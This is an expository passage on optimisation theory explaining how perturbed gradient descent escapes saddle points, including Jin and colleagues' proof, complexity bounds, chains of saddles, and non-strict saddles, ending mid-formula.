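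The single-example gradients need to be smooth because the proof compares two nearby runs that see the same examples. If the gradients' Lipschitz constant L is finite, the sampling errors in the two runs are nearly equal and mostly cancel. If the gradients can jump, as they do in networks with kinked activation functions, the errors may not cancel and can hide the growth of the gap between the runs along the escape direction.

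Averaging m examples per step divides the number of steps by about m, as long as m is at most N, and leaves the total number of examples about the same. More elaborate methods need fewer steps when L is finite. Jin and colleagues list several that need about 1/ε³ steps but use nested loops, and a single-loop method that averages recent points and needs about 1/ε^3.5.

### Matrix factorisation

The 2017 paper applies the theorem to a problem with a known answer. Let M be a symmetric d-by-d matrix with k positive eigenvalues σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_k and all other eigenvalues zero. The task is to find a d-by-k matrix U that minimises half the sum of the squared entries of UUᵀ − M. Every local minimum is global, but the minima form connected surfaces, as in matrix completion, so the function fails the convexity condition of Ge and colleagues.

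Jin and colleagues replace that condition with a weaker one. Near the surface of minima, the downhill direction only has to point sufficiently towards the closest minimum. The function satisfies this, so once gradient descent is near the surface, its distance to the surface shrinks by a constant factor per step. They therefore run the perturbed algorithm until it is close to the surface, then switch to plain gradient descent.

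Their Theorem 8 covers any starting point, including U = 0, which is itself a saddle point. From there, the number of steps needed to come within a distance a of the global minima is of order

kκ⁴ log⁴(dκ/δ) + κ log(σ_k/a),

where κ = σ₁/σ_k is the condition number of M. The dimension d appears only in a logarithm, but the dependence on κ is severe. When κ = 100, the first phase has a factor of 10⁸ and the second a factor of 100.

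The κ⁴ comes from substituting this problem's constants into the general theorem. Up to numerical factors, ℓ is σ₁, the initial gap in f is at most kσ₁², and the required tolerance ε is σ_k²/√σ₁. Then ℓ times the gap divided by ε² is kσ₁⁴/σ_k⁴, or kκ⁴. The tolerance is this small because the theorem uses a single worst-case value of ρ for the whole region. Jin and colleagues suspect that an analysis specific to this problem would reduce the power of κ.

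### Faster methods

Momentum speeds up gradient descent on convex functions, and Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2017) showed in *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* that it also helps perturbed gradient descent find a second-order stationary point faster. They use Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of x in the direction of recent movement, and add the same kind of random draw from a small ball when the gradient is small.

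Momentum can make f rise from one step to the next, so Jin and colleagues track an energy instead, f(x) + ‖v‖²/(2η), where v is the last displacement. The energy falls at every step unless f curves strongly downward between x and the look-ahead point. When a simple test detects this, the algorithm resets the momentum to zero. If the momentum was small, it also tries a step of fixed length forwards and backwards along v and keeps the point where f is lower. The algorithm takes about 1/ε^1.75 steps, compared with 1/ε² for perturbed gradient descent.

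Other methods use second derivatives. Cubic regularisation, which Nesterov and Polyak analysed in 2006, minimises a local quadratic model of f plus a cubic penalty at every step. It needs about 1/ε^1.5 steps, and trust-region methods can match it. But each step requires the full Hessian, which has 10¹² entries for a million variables. In 2016 two groups reached a rate of about 1/ε^1.75 using Hessian-vector products, each of which takes roughly as much computation as a gradient, but their methods have nested loops and more settings to choose. The same year, Levy showed that normalised gradient descent, which uses only the direction of the gradient, reduces the d⁴ factor in Ge and colleagues' bound to d³.

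The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. For bounds that depend only on ε, the last column gives the rate at ε = 0.0001.

| Method | Needs at each step | Steps to a second-order stationary point | At ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of fixed length (Ge and colleagues) | Gradient | d⁴ times a polynomial in 1/ε | – |
| Normalised gradient descent | Gradient | d³ times a polynomial in 1/ε | – |
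| Perturbed gradient descent | Gradient | 1/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Perturbed accelerated gradient descent | Gradient | 1/ε^1.75 | 10⁷ |
| Nested-loop methods of 2016 | Hessian–vector products | 1/ε^1.75 | 10⁷ |
| Cubic regularisation, trust region | Full Hessian | 1/ε^1.5 | 10⁶ |

No algorithm can improve the last rate in general. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, 2025) proves that in high dimension any algorithm, randomized or not, needs at least about 1/ε^1.5 rounds on some function with a Lipschitz Hessian, even with polynomially many parallel queries per round.

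### What is the best rate for gradients alone?

The 2019 paper left open how fast a method can be if it uses only function values and gradients. The best known methods needed about 1/ε^1.75 steps. The best lower bound was about 1/ε^1.714 (the exponent is 12/7), but it applied only to deterministic algorithms, and the escape methods are all randomised.

In June 2026, Zhou's *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* raised the lower bound for deterministic methods to 1/ε^1.75, using a construction that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found. The function is a chain of blocks of variables. Each gradient reveals only one more layer of the chain, and the gradient norm stays above ε until the algorithm reaches the end. Ignoring numerical constants, the chain has Δ√(ρε)/ε² blocks and each takes √(ℓ/√(ρε)) steps to cross, so the algorithm needs at least Δ·ℓ^0.5·ρ^0.25/ε^1.75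 steps. With ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this is a million blocks of ten steps each.

In October 2026, *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the 1/ε^1.75 lower bound in high dimension also holds for every randomised algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 2/3. The bound is for the easier task of finding a point with a small gradient, but it also covers escaping from saddles because every ε-second-order stationary point has a small gradient. Perturbed accelerated gradient descent attains this rate, which settles the 2019 question up to logarithmic factors.

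Plain gradient descent can also reach this rate if it varies its step size. He and Jiang (2026), in *Gradient Descent Achieves O(ε^(−7/4)) Convergence*, developed a schedule with GPT-6.2 Astra Ultra and provided a verification in the proof checker Lean. The schedule mixes short steps with a few very long ones that would be unsafe on their own. One such schedule has 30 steps totaling 199/ℓ, compared with 30/ℓ for 30 ordinary steps. Their theorem covers only first-order stationary points. The method has no randomness and stops as soon as the gradient is small, so from (1, 0) on the two-minimum function it still ends at the saddle. *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε^(−7/4)) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) mentions general procedures that use only gradients to turn methods for first-order stationary points into methods for second-order ones.

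The other question, from 2017, was whether the bound must contain a factor of log d. Jin and colleagues believed that at least one such factor is unavoidable, because their theorem also covers finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix, where the best known running times include one, but they had no proof. For their own algorithm, the quadratic calculation of Ge and colleagues gives about ½ ln(d) · ℓ/√(ρε) steps at a saddle with curvature −√(ρε). This accounts for one of the four log factors in their bound, but does not rule out a different method that avoids it.

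The 2026 lower bounds apply to functions with very many variables, and faster methods are possible when the number of variables, d, is small. *Balancing Gradient and Hessian Queries in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) cites a method that finds a point with a small gradient in about d^0.25/ε^1.625 steps. Ignoring constants, this is fewer than 1/ε^1.75 when d is below 1/√ε, which is 100 variables at ε = 0.0001. The best rate for a given d is still unknown. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (2026) proves a lower bound for randomised methods but leaves open whether it holds in lower dimensions than the proof requires.

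## Why gradient descent leaves a saddle point after a random perturbation

The guarantee for perturbed gradient descent depends on one claim about saddle points. Suppose the gradient at x̃ is small, but f curves strongly downward in some direction there. If the algorithm moves x̃ by a tiny random amount and then takes T ordinary gradient steps, f will almost certainly end at least F/2 lower than at x̃, where T and F are the waiting time and the drop from the previous section. The claim is hard to prove because the only facts known about f near x̃ are the limits ℓ and ρ on how fast its gradient and Hessian change. Jin and colleagues proved it in 2017 and found a much simpler proof in 2019, which appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2021.

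Let H be the Hessian at x̃, −γ its lowest eigenvalue, and e₁ the corresponding eigenvector. In this section, γ ≥ √(ρε) is the size of the negative curvature, not a discount factor. The step size η is 1/ℓ, and the perturbed point is uniformly distributed over a ball of radius R around x̃. As before, ι is the logarithmic factor in T and F.

### Every step lowers f by a known amount

For any step s away from a point x, smoothness implies that

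f(x + s) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·s + (ℓ/2)‖s‖².

The term ∇f(x)·s is the change in f if the slope stayed constant, and the last term is the most that a curvature of up to ℓ can add. A gradient step is s = −η∇f(x). The slope term is then −η‖∇f(x)‖², and the last term is at most half that size when η is at most 1/ℓ. So

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − (η/2)‖∇f(x)‖².

This is the descent lemma. It assumes that f is smooth and that the step points along the negative gradient of f itself. With another update rule, the slope term could be positive and f could rise. On the two-minimum function, a step of size 0.1 from (1, 0) lowers f from 0.5 to 0.405, and the lemma guarantees a bit more than half of that drop.

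When the gradient norm is above ε, each step lowers f by at least ηε²/2, so this case needs no further argument. Near a saddle point the gradient may be close to zero, so the lemma guarantees almost no decrease from a single step. The rest of the proof applies the lemma to many steps at once.

### A run that does not descend stays close to its start

A gradient step has length η‖∇f(x)‖, so the descent lemma also limits how long a step can be for a given drop in f:

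‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖² ≤ 2η(f(x_t) − f(x_{t+1})).

Adding this up over t steps gives 2η times the total drop on the right. On the left, the squared distance from start to finish is at most t times the sum of the squared step lengths, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

‖x_t − x₀‖ ≤ √(2ηt · (f(x₀) − f(x_t))).

Jin and colleagues call this "improve or localize", meaning that either f falls a lot or the iterates stay near their starting point. For example, if η = 0.1 and f has fallen by less than 0.001 after 100 steps, the current iterate is at most about 0.14 from the start. Since f never rises, the same limit holds for every earlier iterate.

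This step of the proof works because the same gradient determines both how far the run moves and how much f falls. It doesn't involve the Hessian or require a saddle point. In 2017, Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a much longer argument. They split the space into directions with significant negative curvature and all other directions, then tracked the run in each part using a quadratic model of f.

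Now call a run stuck if it starts in the ball around x̃ and lowers f by less than F in T steps. With the proof's values for T, F and R, a stuck run never gets further from x̃ than

S = √(ε/ρ)/(4ι).

The Hessian at any point within that distance differs from H by at most ρS ≤ γ/(4ι). The curvature is therefore nearly constant along a stuck run, although f as a whole may be far from quadratic.

### Two nearby runs cannot both be stuck

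Take two starting points in the ball that differ only along e₁, by a distance h, and suppose that both runs are stuck. Let u_t be the gap between them after t steps, a vector that starts with length h and points along e₁. Each run subtracts η times its own gradient, so

u_{t+1} = u_t − η(∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x′_t)).

The difference between the gradients at two points is the average Hessian along the segment between them, multiplied by the gap. Since both runs stay within S of x̃, this average equals H plus some matrix Δ_t that stretches no vector by more than ρS. This gives

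u_{t+1} = (I − ηH)u_t − ηΔ_t u_t,

where I is the identity matrix. If f were exactly quadratic, Δ_t would be zero. The gap would keep pointing along e₁ and grow by a factor of 1 + ηγ at each step, reaching h(1 + ηγ)ᵗ after t steps. This is the main term, and the proof has to show that the Δ_t terms cannot cancel it.

At each step, Δ_t adds an error of length at most ηρS times the current gap. Each later step multiplies the length of this error by at most 1 + ηγ, because H is symmetric. I − ηH is then symmetric too, and a symmetric matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor of its largest absolute eigenvalue. With η = 1/ℓ, the eigenvalues of I − ηH all lie between 0 and 1 + ηγ, so the error grows no faster than the main term. This argument can fail for a matrix that is not symmetric, because such a matrix can stretch some vectors by far more than its largest absolute eigenvalue.

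As long as the gap is at most twice the main term, the error from each step ends up at most 2ηρS times the main term. Over T steps these errors add up to at most 2ηρST times the main term, and the constants in the proof make 2ηρST equal to ½. The gap therefore stays between half and one and a half times the main term, so by induction it is at most twice the main term at every step.

The waiting time T is long enough for the main term to double at least ι times. The final gap is then at least ½ · 2^ι · h. But two points within S of x̃ are at most 2S apart, so

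h ≤ 4S/2^ι.

If the two starting points are further apart than this along e₁, at least one run must lower f by at least F.

The argument does not identify which run escapes, so it does not need to locate the ridge from which f falls away on both sides. When the gradient at x̃ is not exactly zero, this ridge does not pass through x̃. If the gradient has size ε and points along e₁, the ridge can be about √(ε/ρ) away, far outside the ball. A proof that followed a single run would have to locate it. Comparing two runs avoids this, because whatever pushes both runs equally cancels in the difference between them.

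### How much of the ball is stuck

The stuck region is the set of starting points in the ball from which gradient descent lowers f by less than F in T steps. Any two stuck points on the same line parallel to e₁ are at most w = 4S/2^ι apart, so the stuck part of each line fits in a segment of length w. The lines that cross the ball form a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of the same radius, like the shadow of a globe on a wall. The stuck region therefore has volume at most w times the volume of that shadow. Dividing by the volume of the whole ball gives

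probability of a stuck start ≤ (w/R) · √(d/π).

The ratio of shadow to ball is about 0.64/R in two dimensions, 0.75/R in three, and about 0.4√d/R for large d. The factor √d appears because a random point in a high-dimensional ball is usually close to the centre along any given direction. Its coordinate along e₁ is typically about R/√d, which is a thousandth of R when d is a million. In that dimension, a slab of thickness 0.01R through the centre contains nearly the whole ball. So the stuck region must be much thinner than R/√d for a random point to be likely to miss it.

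This takes few extra steps because the limit on the thickness falls exponentially with the waiting time, roughly halving with each additional ℓ/√(ρε) steps. To cancel a factor of √d, ι has to rise by ½ log₂ d, and slightly more because the failure bound also contains powers of ι. The table gives the smallest ι that the 2019 proof allows when ℓ = ρ = f(x₀) − f* = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01.

| Variables | Shadow-to-ball ratio, times R | Smallest ι | Waiting time T |
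|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 83 | 830 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 89 | 890 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 12,600 | 94 | 940 |

Increasing the number of variables from a thousand to a billion makes the ratio a thousand times larger but the waiting time only about 13% longer.

From any starting point outside the stuck region, gradient descent lowers f by at least F. Since the random perturbation raises f by less than F/2, f ends at least F/2 below its value at x̃, which proves the claim.

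### Why a flat disk is not good enough

If f is quadratic and x̃ is a saddle, the stuck region consists of the points whose coordinate along e₁ is close to zero. In two dimensions this is a straight strip through the centre of the ball, and in three it is a flat disk perpendicular to e₁. When the Hessian varies, the region bends. Jin and colleagues describe it both as a thin deformed disk and as a thin pancake. It may tilt, sag or ripple, but its thickness along e₁ is small everywhere.

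The function f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + x²y shows the bending near its saddle point at the origin, where e₁ is the y direction. A gradient step of size 0.1 turns x into about 0.9x, and y into 1.1y − 0.1x². The runs that converge to the saddle start on a curve close to the parabola y = 0.34x², rather than on the line y = 0. A run from (0.1, 0) starts about 0.0034 below the curve and is 0.1 away from it after about 35 steps. After 100 steps, only the runs that started within about 0.000007 of the curve are still within 0.1 of it. Their starting points form a strip about 0.000015 thick. A straight strip containing all of these points for x between −0.1 and 0.1 would have to be at least 0.0034 thick, more than 200 times as much.

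In high dimensions, this difference decides whether the proof gives a useful bound. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing the pancake with a flat disk loses polynomial factors in d, and a rough calculation shows how. Take two starting points that differ by R in a direction perpendicular to e₁. If f were exactly quadratic, the points would never differ along e₁. But the Hessian of f can vary by up to ρS, so each step can turn a small part of the gap between them into a gap along e₁, where it grows. The total effect is the same as if the two points had started up to R · ρS/γ apart along e₁, which can be as much as R/(4ι).

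The pancake can therefore rise or fall by about R/(4ι) between its centre and its edge. With a million variables and ι = 89, this is R/356, nearly three times a random point's typical coordinate along e₁. A flat disk thick enough to cover this rise and fall contains more than 99% of the ball, so it gives no useful bound on the probability of getting stuck.

The flat-disk argument would need S to shrink like 1/√d. By the improve or localise lemma, F is proportional to S² when T is fixed, so F would shrink like 1/d and the bound on the number of steps would grow like d. The two-run argument avoids this because it compares points only along lines parallel to e₁. The stuck segment may lie at a different height on each line, which changes the shape of the region but not the limit on its volume. The error terms only have to stay below half the main term, a condition that does not involve d.

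Jordan (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Optimization*, attributes the difficulty to a changing Hessian combined with a large step size of order 1/ℓ. Ge and colleagues had avoided it by taking very small steps, but their bound then had a high power of d. Jin and colleagues needed only that the stuck region is thin, so they could keep the large step without knowing the region's shape.

The proof uses only one direction of negative curvature. If there are several, the stuck region is usually thin along each of them, so the chance of getting stuck is often much smaller than the bound.

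### How far f can fall limits the number of escapes

Over a whole run, f can fall by at most f(x₀) − f*. An ordinary step with gradient norm above ε lowers f by at least ε²/(2ℓ), so there can be at most 2ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² of these steps. An escape from a saddle lowers f by at least F/2, so there can be at most 2(f(x₀) − f*)/F escapes, each lasting T steps. Jin and colleagues choose a run long enough that these steps and the escapes can each take up at most a quarter of it, and conclude that at least half of the iterates are ε-second-order stationary points. For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, every escape has to succeed, so ι must also grow with the logarithm of the length of the run.

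With a thousand variables and the values used in the table, the proof allows at most 20,000 steep steps but about 6 × 10¹⁰ escapes of 830 steps each. The allowance for escapes therefore accounts for nearly all of the 2 × 10¹⁴ steps in the theorem. The limit on escapes is this large because the proof guarantees a drop in f of only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for each one. At a saddle with curvature −0.1 and ρ = 1, there is always a point along e₁ where f is at least 0.0006 lower. The proof guarantees so little of this drop because it covers the run only while the curvature is almost constant.

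The 2019 count also has a gap. The bound on the total number of perturbations relies on each one lowering f, but a perturbation at a second-order stationary point may not lower it. For instance, once a run on the two-minimum function reaches (0, 1), the algorithm keeps perturbing it every T steps and f stays about the same.

Criscitiello and Boumal (2019), in *Efficiently escaping saddle points on manifolds*, count more carefully. They bound only the number of perturbations at points with strong negative curvature. If N perturbations would fit into the run, at most N/4 happen at such points. The steep steps take up at most a quarter of the run, so at least 3N/4 perturbations take place. Therefore, at least two thirds of the perturbed points are ε-second-order stationary points. This differs from the statement about half of all iterates, but it is just as useful in practice, because a perturbed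 point picked at random is suitable with probability at least about two thirds.

### Where the limits on f have to hold

The two-run argument needs the bound on the Hessian to hold only within a distance S of x̃. Criscitiello and Boumal use this to extend the method to problems where x must stay on a curved surface. One example is finding the leading eigenvector of a symmetric matrix A by maximising ½xᵀAx over vectors of length 1, which form a sphere.

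On a sphere there is no simple way to subtract one run from another. After a perturbation, the algorithm therefore takes all T steps in the flat space tangent to the surface at x̃ before mapping the result back onto the surface. The proof works almost unchanged in the flat space. If a run reaches the edge of the region where the bounds on f hold, the algorithm stops it there, and f has already fallen far enough by the improve-or-localise argument.

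For the eigenvector problem, Criscitiello and Boumal give explicit constants of 2.5‖A‖ for the gradient and 9‖A‖ for the Hessian, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The algorithm needs these constants to set its step size, radius and waiting time, but nobody knows them for most problems, so Criscitiello and Boumal call the method mostly theoretical. Plain gradient descent can avoid needing ℓ by testing several step sizes at each point, but they report that this causes difficulties for the two-run argument. One likely reason is that the formula for the gap assumes both runs use the same step size.

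Some functions, such as the two-minimum function, have no single ℓ or ρ. In that function, the curvature along y grows without limit. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) adapts the algorithm and proof of Jin and colleagues to functions whose bounds on the gradient and Hessian may grow with the value of f. Its constants depend on how fast these bounds grow and on the value of f at the starting point. The starting value matters because gradient descent with a suitable step size never increases f, so apart from small rises caused by perturbations, f stays at or below its starting value.

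## When the perturbation helps and when it does not

Gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a strict saddle point, even without noise. A perturbation mostly makes the escape faster, saving anywhere from a few dozen steps to a number exponential in the dimension. At some points the perturbation does not help at all, and the conditions in the theorems indicate which.

### What a random start already achieves

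Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddle points by showing that the starting points that lead to a saddle have zero volume. Close to a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer than d dimensions, such as the line y = 0 in the two-minimum example, and such a surface has zero volume. A run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some number of updates. With a step size below 1/ℓ, every multiplier 1 − ηλ is positive, so the update is invertible and cannot map a region with positive volume onto the surface. The starting points that reach the surface after any given number of updates therefore have zero volume, and so does the union of these sets over all numbers of updates.

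The theorem describes where a run converges, but does not guarantee that it converges. On a function without a lowest value, for example, a run may descend forever. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that form continuous curves or surfaces, and to some functions whose curvature has no global bound.

Some relatives of gradient descent need a little noise even to guarantee that a run from a random start avoids strict saddles. Schedule-free methods, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace a hand-designed schedule of step sizes with averaging. A point z takes the gradient steps, x is the running average of z, and the method computes its gradients at y = (1 − β)z + βx, often with β = 0.9 or higher. *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (Chae and Kim, 2026) treats the pair (y, x) as a single point in 2d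 dimensions. The pairs that lead to strict saddles again have zero volume in that space. But after the first step the average contains only one point, so x and y coincide, and all the pairs a run can start from lie on a d-dimensional surface. That surface also has zero volume, so a random start no longer guarantees that the run misses the pairs that lead to strict saddles.

Chae and Kim solve this by adding one random vector to z after the first step. For any constant step size below 1/ℓ, the run then almost surely does not converge to a strict saddle, however small the vector. Their theorem, like that of Lee and colleagues, does not limit how long the run may stay near a strict saddle.

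### A chain of saddles

Gradient descent can take a very long time to escape saddle points. Du, Lee and colleagues (*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, 2017) built functions on which a run must pass d saddles in a row, and each saddle makes the next harder to leave.

Two variables are enough to show the idea. Near the origin, let f = −γx₁² + Lx₂² with L > γ > 0, so that f decreases along x₁. Moving in that direction leads to a second saddle at (2, 0), near which f = L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂² up to a constant and decreases along x₂. The minimum is at (2, 2). While gradient descent with step size η leaves the first saddle, each step multiplies x₂ by 1 − 2ηL. The longer it takes to leave, the closer it gets to the line x₂ = 0, on which it would converge to the second saddle. Du and colleagues calculate that passing both saddles takes at least (L + γ)/γ times as many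 steps as passing the first.

With d variables, the saddles are at (0, …, 0), (c, 0, …, 0) and so on up to (c, …, c, 0), and the minimum is at (c, …, c). Polynomial pieces join the quadratic ones smoothly. Reflecting the construction in every coordinate gives 2ᵈ equally good minima, so the starting point can be anywhere in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ.

The table shows a run with L = e ≈ 2.72, γ = 1 and step size 1/(4L), in which every coordinate starts at 0.5. The run leaves a saddle when the escape coordinate reaches e. The figures exclude the joining pieces, which take only a few steps each.

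| Saddle | Escape coordinate on arrival | Steps to leave without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 56 |
| 3 | 10⁻²⁰ | 290 |
| 4 | 10⁻¹⁰⁷ | 1,500 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵⁴⁶ | 7,500 |

An ordinary computer program would do worse, because double-precision arithmetic has no positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The program would round the last coordinate to zero, and the run would never leave the fifth saddle.

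A perturbation removes the effect of this history. A random draw from a ball of radius e/100 resets the escape coordinate to about 0.01, and the run then needs about 33 steps to leave any saddle.

Du and colleagues' theorem concerns smooth functions whose ℓ, ρ and largest value of |f| grow at most polynomially in d. With probability one, plain gradient descent from a uniformly random point in the cube stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. For the constants above, the bound is 3.72 to the power d − 1, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ steps for 20 variables. Starting from a Gaussian distribution instead does not help. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵈ, perturbed gradient descent gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d.

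Du and colleagues also ran both methods with 5 and 10 variables and several values of L. The step size was 1/(4L), and the perturbed runs added noise of radius e/100 whenever the gradient norm was below γe/100, at most every other step. The perturbed version was faster in every experiment. It took about the same time at each saddle, while the time plain gradient descent took grew by a roughly constant factor from one saddle to the next. That factor was larger when L/γ was larger.

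These functions were designed to make gradient descent slow, and they show only that no general polynomial bound exists without noise. Their minima lie outside the region where runs start, and Du and colleagues left open whether plain gradient descent can be as slow when the minima lie inside it. They also point to a matrix square-root problem on which gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from all saddles. But the construction shows why the timing of the noise matters. A single perturbation at the beginning amounts to another random start, so it would not speed up gradient descent's passage along the chain of saddles.

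### Many computers sharing one problem

Perturbations also help when several computers, or agents, minimise a sum of functions and each has access only to its own term. In distributed gradient descent, every agent keeps its own copy of x. At each step it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies, then moves along its own negative gradient. Qin, Cantoni and Pu (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization*, add independent Gaussian noise to each agent's gradient.

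With averaging, the agents no longer follow the gradient of the function they want to minimise. But if the averaging weights are symmetric, so that agent i gives agent j the same weight as j gives i, the combined update is exactly gradient descent on another function, which adds a penalty for disagreement to the sum of the agents' terms. The escape proof can then be applied to this new function, with the noise moving the agents away from its saddle points as usual.

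In one of their examples, 20 agents minimise a sum of fourth-degree polynomials in two variables, which has one saddle and two minima. All agents start at (1 − 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵), very close to the line that leads into the saddle. They need about 500 steps to escape the saddle and approach a minimum without noise, and about 100 with it. In a tiny classifier with two weights and five agents, the agents need about 600 steps without noise and 100 with it. The starting points were chosen to be bad, so the gap is larger than it would be from a typical random start.

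The theorem guarantees far less than these examples suggest. Let ρ here be a tuning parameter, not the Hessian constant. The bound on the number of steps grows as ρ⁷, while the guaranteed distance to a minimum shrinks only as ρ^(−1/4), so halving that distance multiplies the bound by 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

### Saddles without negative curvature

The escape proofs need negative curvature, which makes a small displacement grow by a constant factor per step. The origin is a stationary point of f(x, y) = x² + y³ but not a minimum, since f(0, y) is negative when y < 0. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so f has no negative curvature at the origin, which therefore passes the second-order test.

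With a step size of 0.1, each step changes y to y − 0.3y². If a perturbation moves y to −0.001, the next step increases its distance from zero by only 0.0000003, and escaping takes about 3,300 steps. A perturbation to +0.001 does not help, because y then moves slowly back towards zero. The table compares this function with a strict saddle and with a saddle whose first downhill term is of fourth order. Each run uses a step size of 0.1 and starts on a downhill side.

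| Shape of f along y | Steps from distance 0.001 to 1 | Steps from distance 0.0001 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −y²/2 | 73 | 97 |
| y³ | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| −y⁴/4 | 5 million | 500 million |

A perturbation ten times smaller adds a fixed number of steps at the strict saddle, but it multiplies the escape time at the other saddles by 10 or 100. The theorem for perturbed gradient descent still holds for x² + y³ near the origin, but its guarantee is weak. With ρ = 6 and ε = 0.01, every point on the line x = 0 with y between −0.04 and 0.04 is an ε-second-order stationary point, so the algorithm may return any of them even though f is unbounded below.

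Repeated perturbations will eventually get the run past a saddle point with one flat direction, but with many flat directions it can be intractable to determine whether any nearby point has a lower value. One example is the sum of terms M_ij·x_i²·x_j² over all i and j, for a given matrix M. All its derivatives up to the third vanish at the origin, and the origin is a local minimum exactly when the sum is never negative. Deciding this is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Lee and colleagues cite hardness results of this kind for fourth-degree polynomials.

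Jin and colleagues describe the boundary in terms of nth-order stationary points, which satisfy the necessary conditions for a local minimum up to the nth derivative. Nesterov showed in 2000 that finding them is NP-hard for n ≥ 4. For n = 3, Anandkumar and Ge gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2016, but it uses third derivatives. In 2019 it was open whether a simple variant of gradient descent could also find third-order stationary points, and Jin and colleagues thought it unlikely that the overhead would again be only logarithmic.

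Neural networks do have non-strict saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. A simple example is a chain that multiplies its input by one weight after another and should output 1 for input 1. With two weights the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its Hessian at a = b = 0 has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the saddle there is strict. With three weights the loss is ½(abc − 1)², and all its second derivatives are zero when the weights are zero, so the saddle is not strict. If every weight starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.1, the weights reach 0.5 after about 70 steps in the chain of two, 10,000 in the chain of three, and 5 million in a chain of four. The plateaus that Rawal and DeWeese analyse in deep networks have the same cause.

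For linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) uses a result that limits where non-strict saddles can be. At a stationary point, the product of the weight matrices has some rank k. If another matrix of rank k fits the data better, the point is a strict saddle. Non-strict saddles can therefore occur only where the product is the best fit for its rank but a higher-rank matrix would fit better. One such point has all weights equal to zero, since zero is the only matrix of rank 0. With three or more layers and no bias terms, this point is a non-strict saddle, and the same holds for a network with tanh units, since tanh is nearly linear close to zero.

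### Noise that misses the escape direction

A run stays stuck if the noise has no component along the escape direction, as in the two-minimum example, but even a tiny component is enough to escape. If the curvature is −1, the step size is 0.1, and the noise is a million times weaker along the escape direction than elsewhere, escaping takes about 145 extra steps.

Stochastic gradient descent may not need artificial noise to escape saddle points. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) replace the requirement of noise in every direction with a weaker condition, which they call correlated negative curvature. At each point, the average squared component of the per-example gradients along the Hessian eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue must stay above a fixed positive number. They found that stochastic gradients do have a strong component along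 such directions in certain machine-learning models.

Symmetry can prevent the randomness in stochastic gradients from moving the weights off a saddle point. Suppose two hidden units of a network have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. Swapping the units changes nothing, so their gradients are identical on every training example. The units therefore remain copies of each other however the examples are drawn, and together they can do no more than a single unit could. Often the only way to lower the loss is to make them differ, but the gradient of every example is zero in that direction. Adding artificial noise to the weights separates the units at once.

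The factor 1/ν⁴ in the bound of Daneshmand and colleagues, where ν is the smallest variance along the escape direction, is probably very pessimistic. Making ν a thousand times smaller makes the bound 10¹² times larger, but would delay the escape by only about 36 steps on a quadratic saddle with curvature −1 and step size 0.1.

Adaptive methods such as Adagrad and RMSprop divide the step in each coordinate by a running measure of recent gradients in that coordinate. In *Asymptotic study of stochastic adaptive algorithm in non-convex landscape*, Gadat and Gavra (2020) proved that these methods almost surely converge to stationary points when the step size shrinks suitably. Their proof that the limit is a local minimum also requires the noise to have at least a fixed share of its variance along every direction, so rescaling the coordinates does not remove the need for noise along the directions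 that lead away from a saddle point.

Some problems have infinitely many directions, and equal noise in all of them would have infinite length. One example is choosing a whole probability distribution, such as the distribution of weights in an infinitely wide layer of a neural network. The usual method, Wasserstein gradient flow, represents the distribution by many particles and moves each of them downhill, but it can get stuck at saddles in the space of distributions. One can perturb it by drawing a random vector field and moving every particle a short distance along the field. Kim and Suzuki proposed this in 2024 with a fixed kind of random field, but they had no proof that it works.

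Yamamoto, Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points*, use the curvature to shape the noise. They give the random field a covariance equal to the square of the Hessian, so its variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is λ². Strongly curved directions receive most of the noise, whether they curve up or down, and flat directions receive none. They prove that the algorithm reaches a point with gradient norm at most ε and no curvature below −δ in a time of order

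(F(μ₀) − F*) · (1/ε² + 1/δ⁴),

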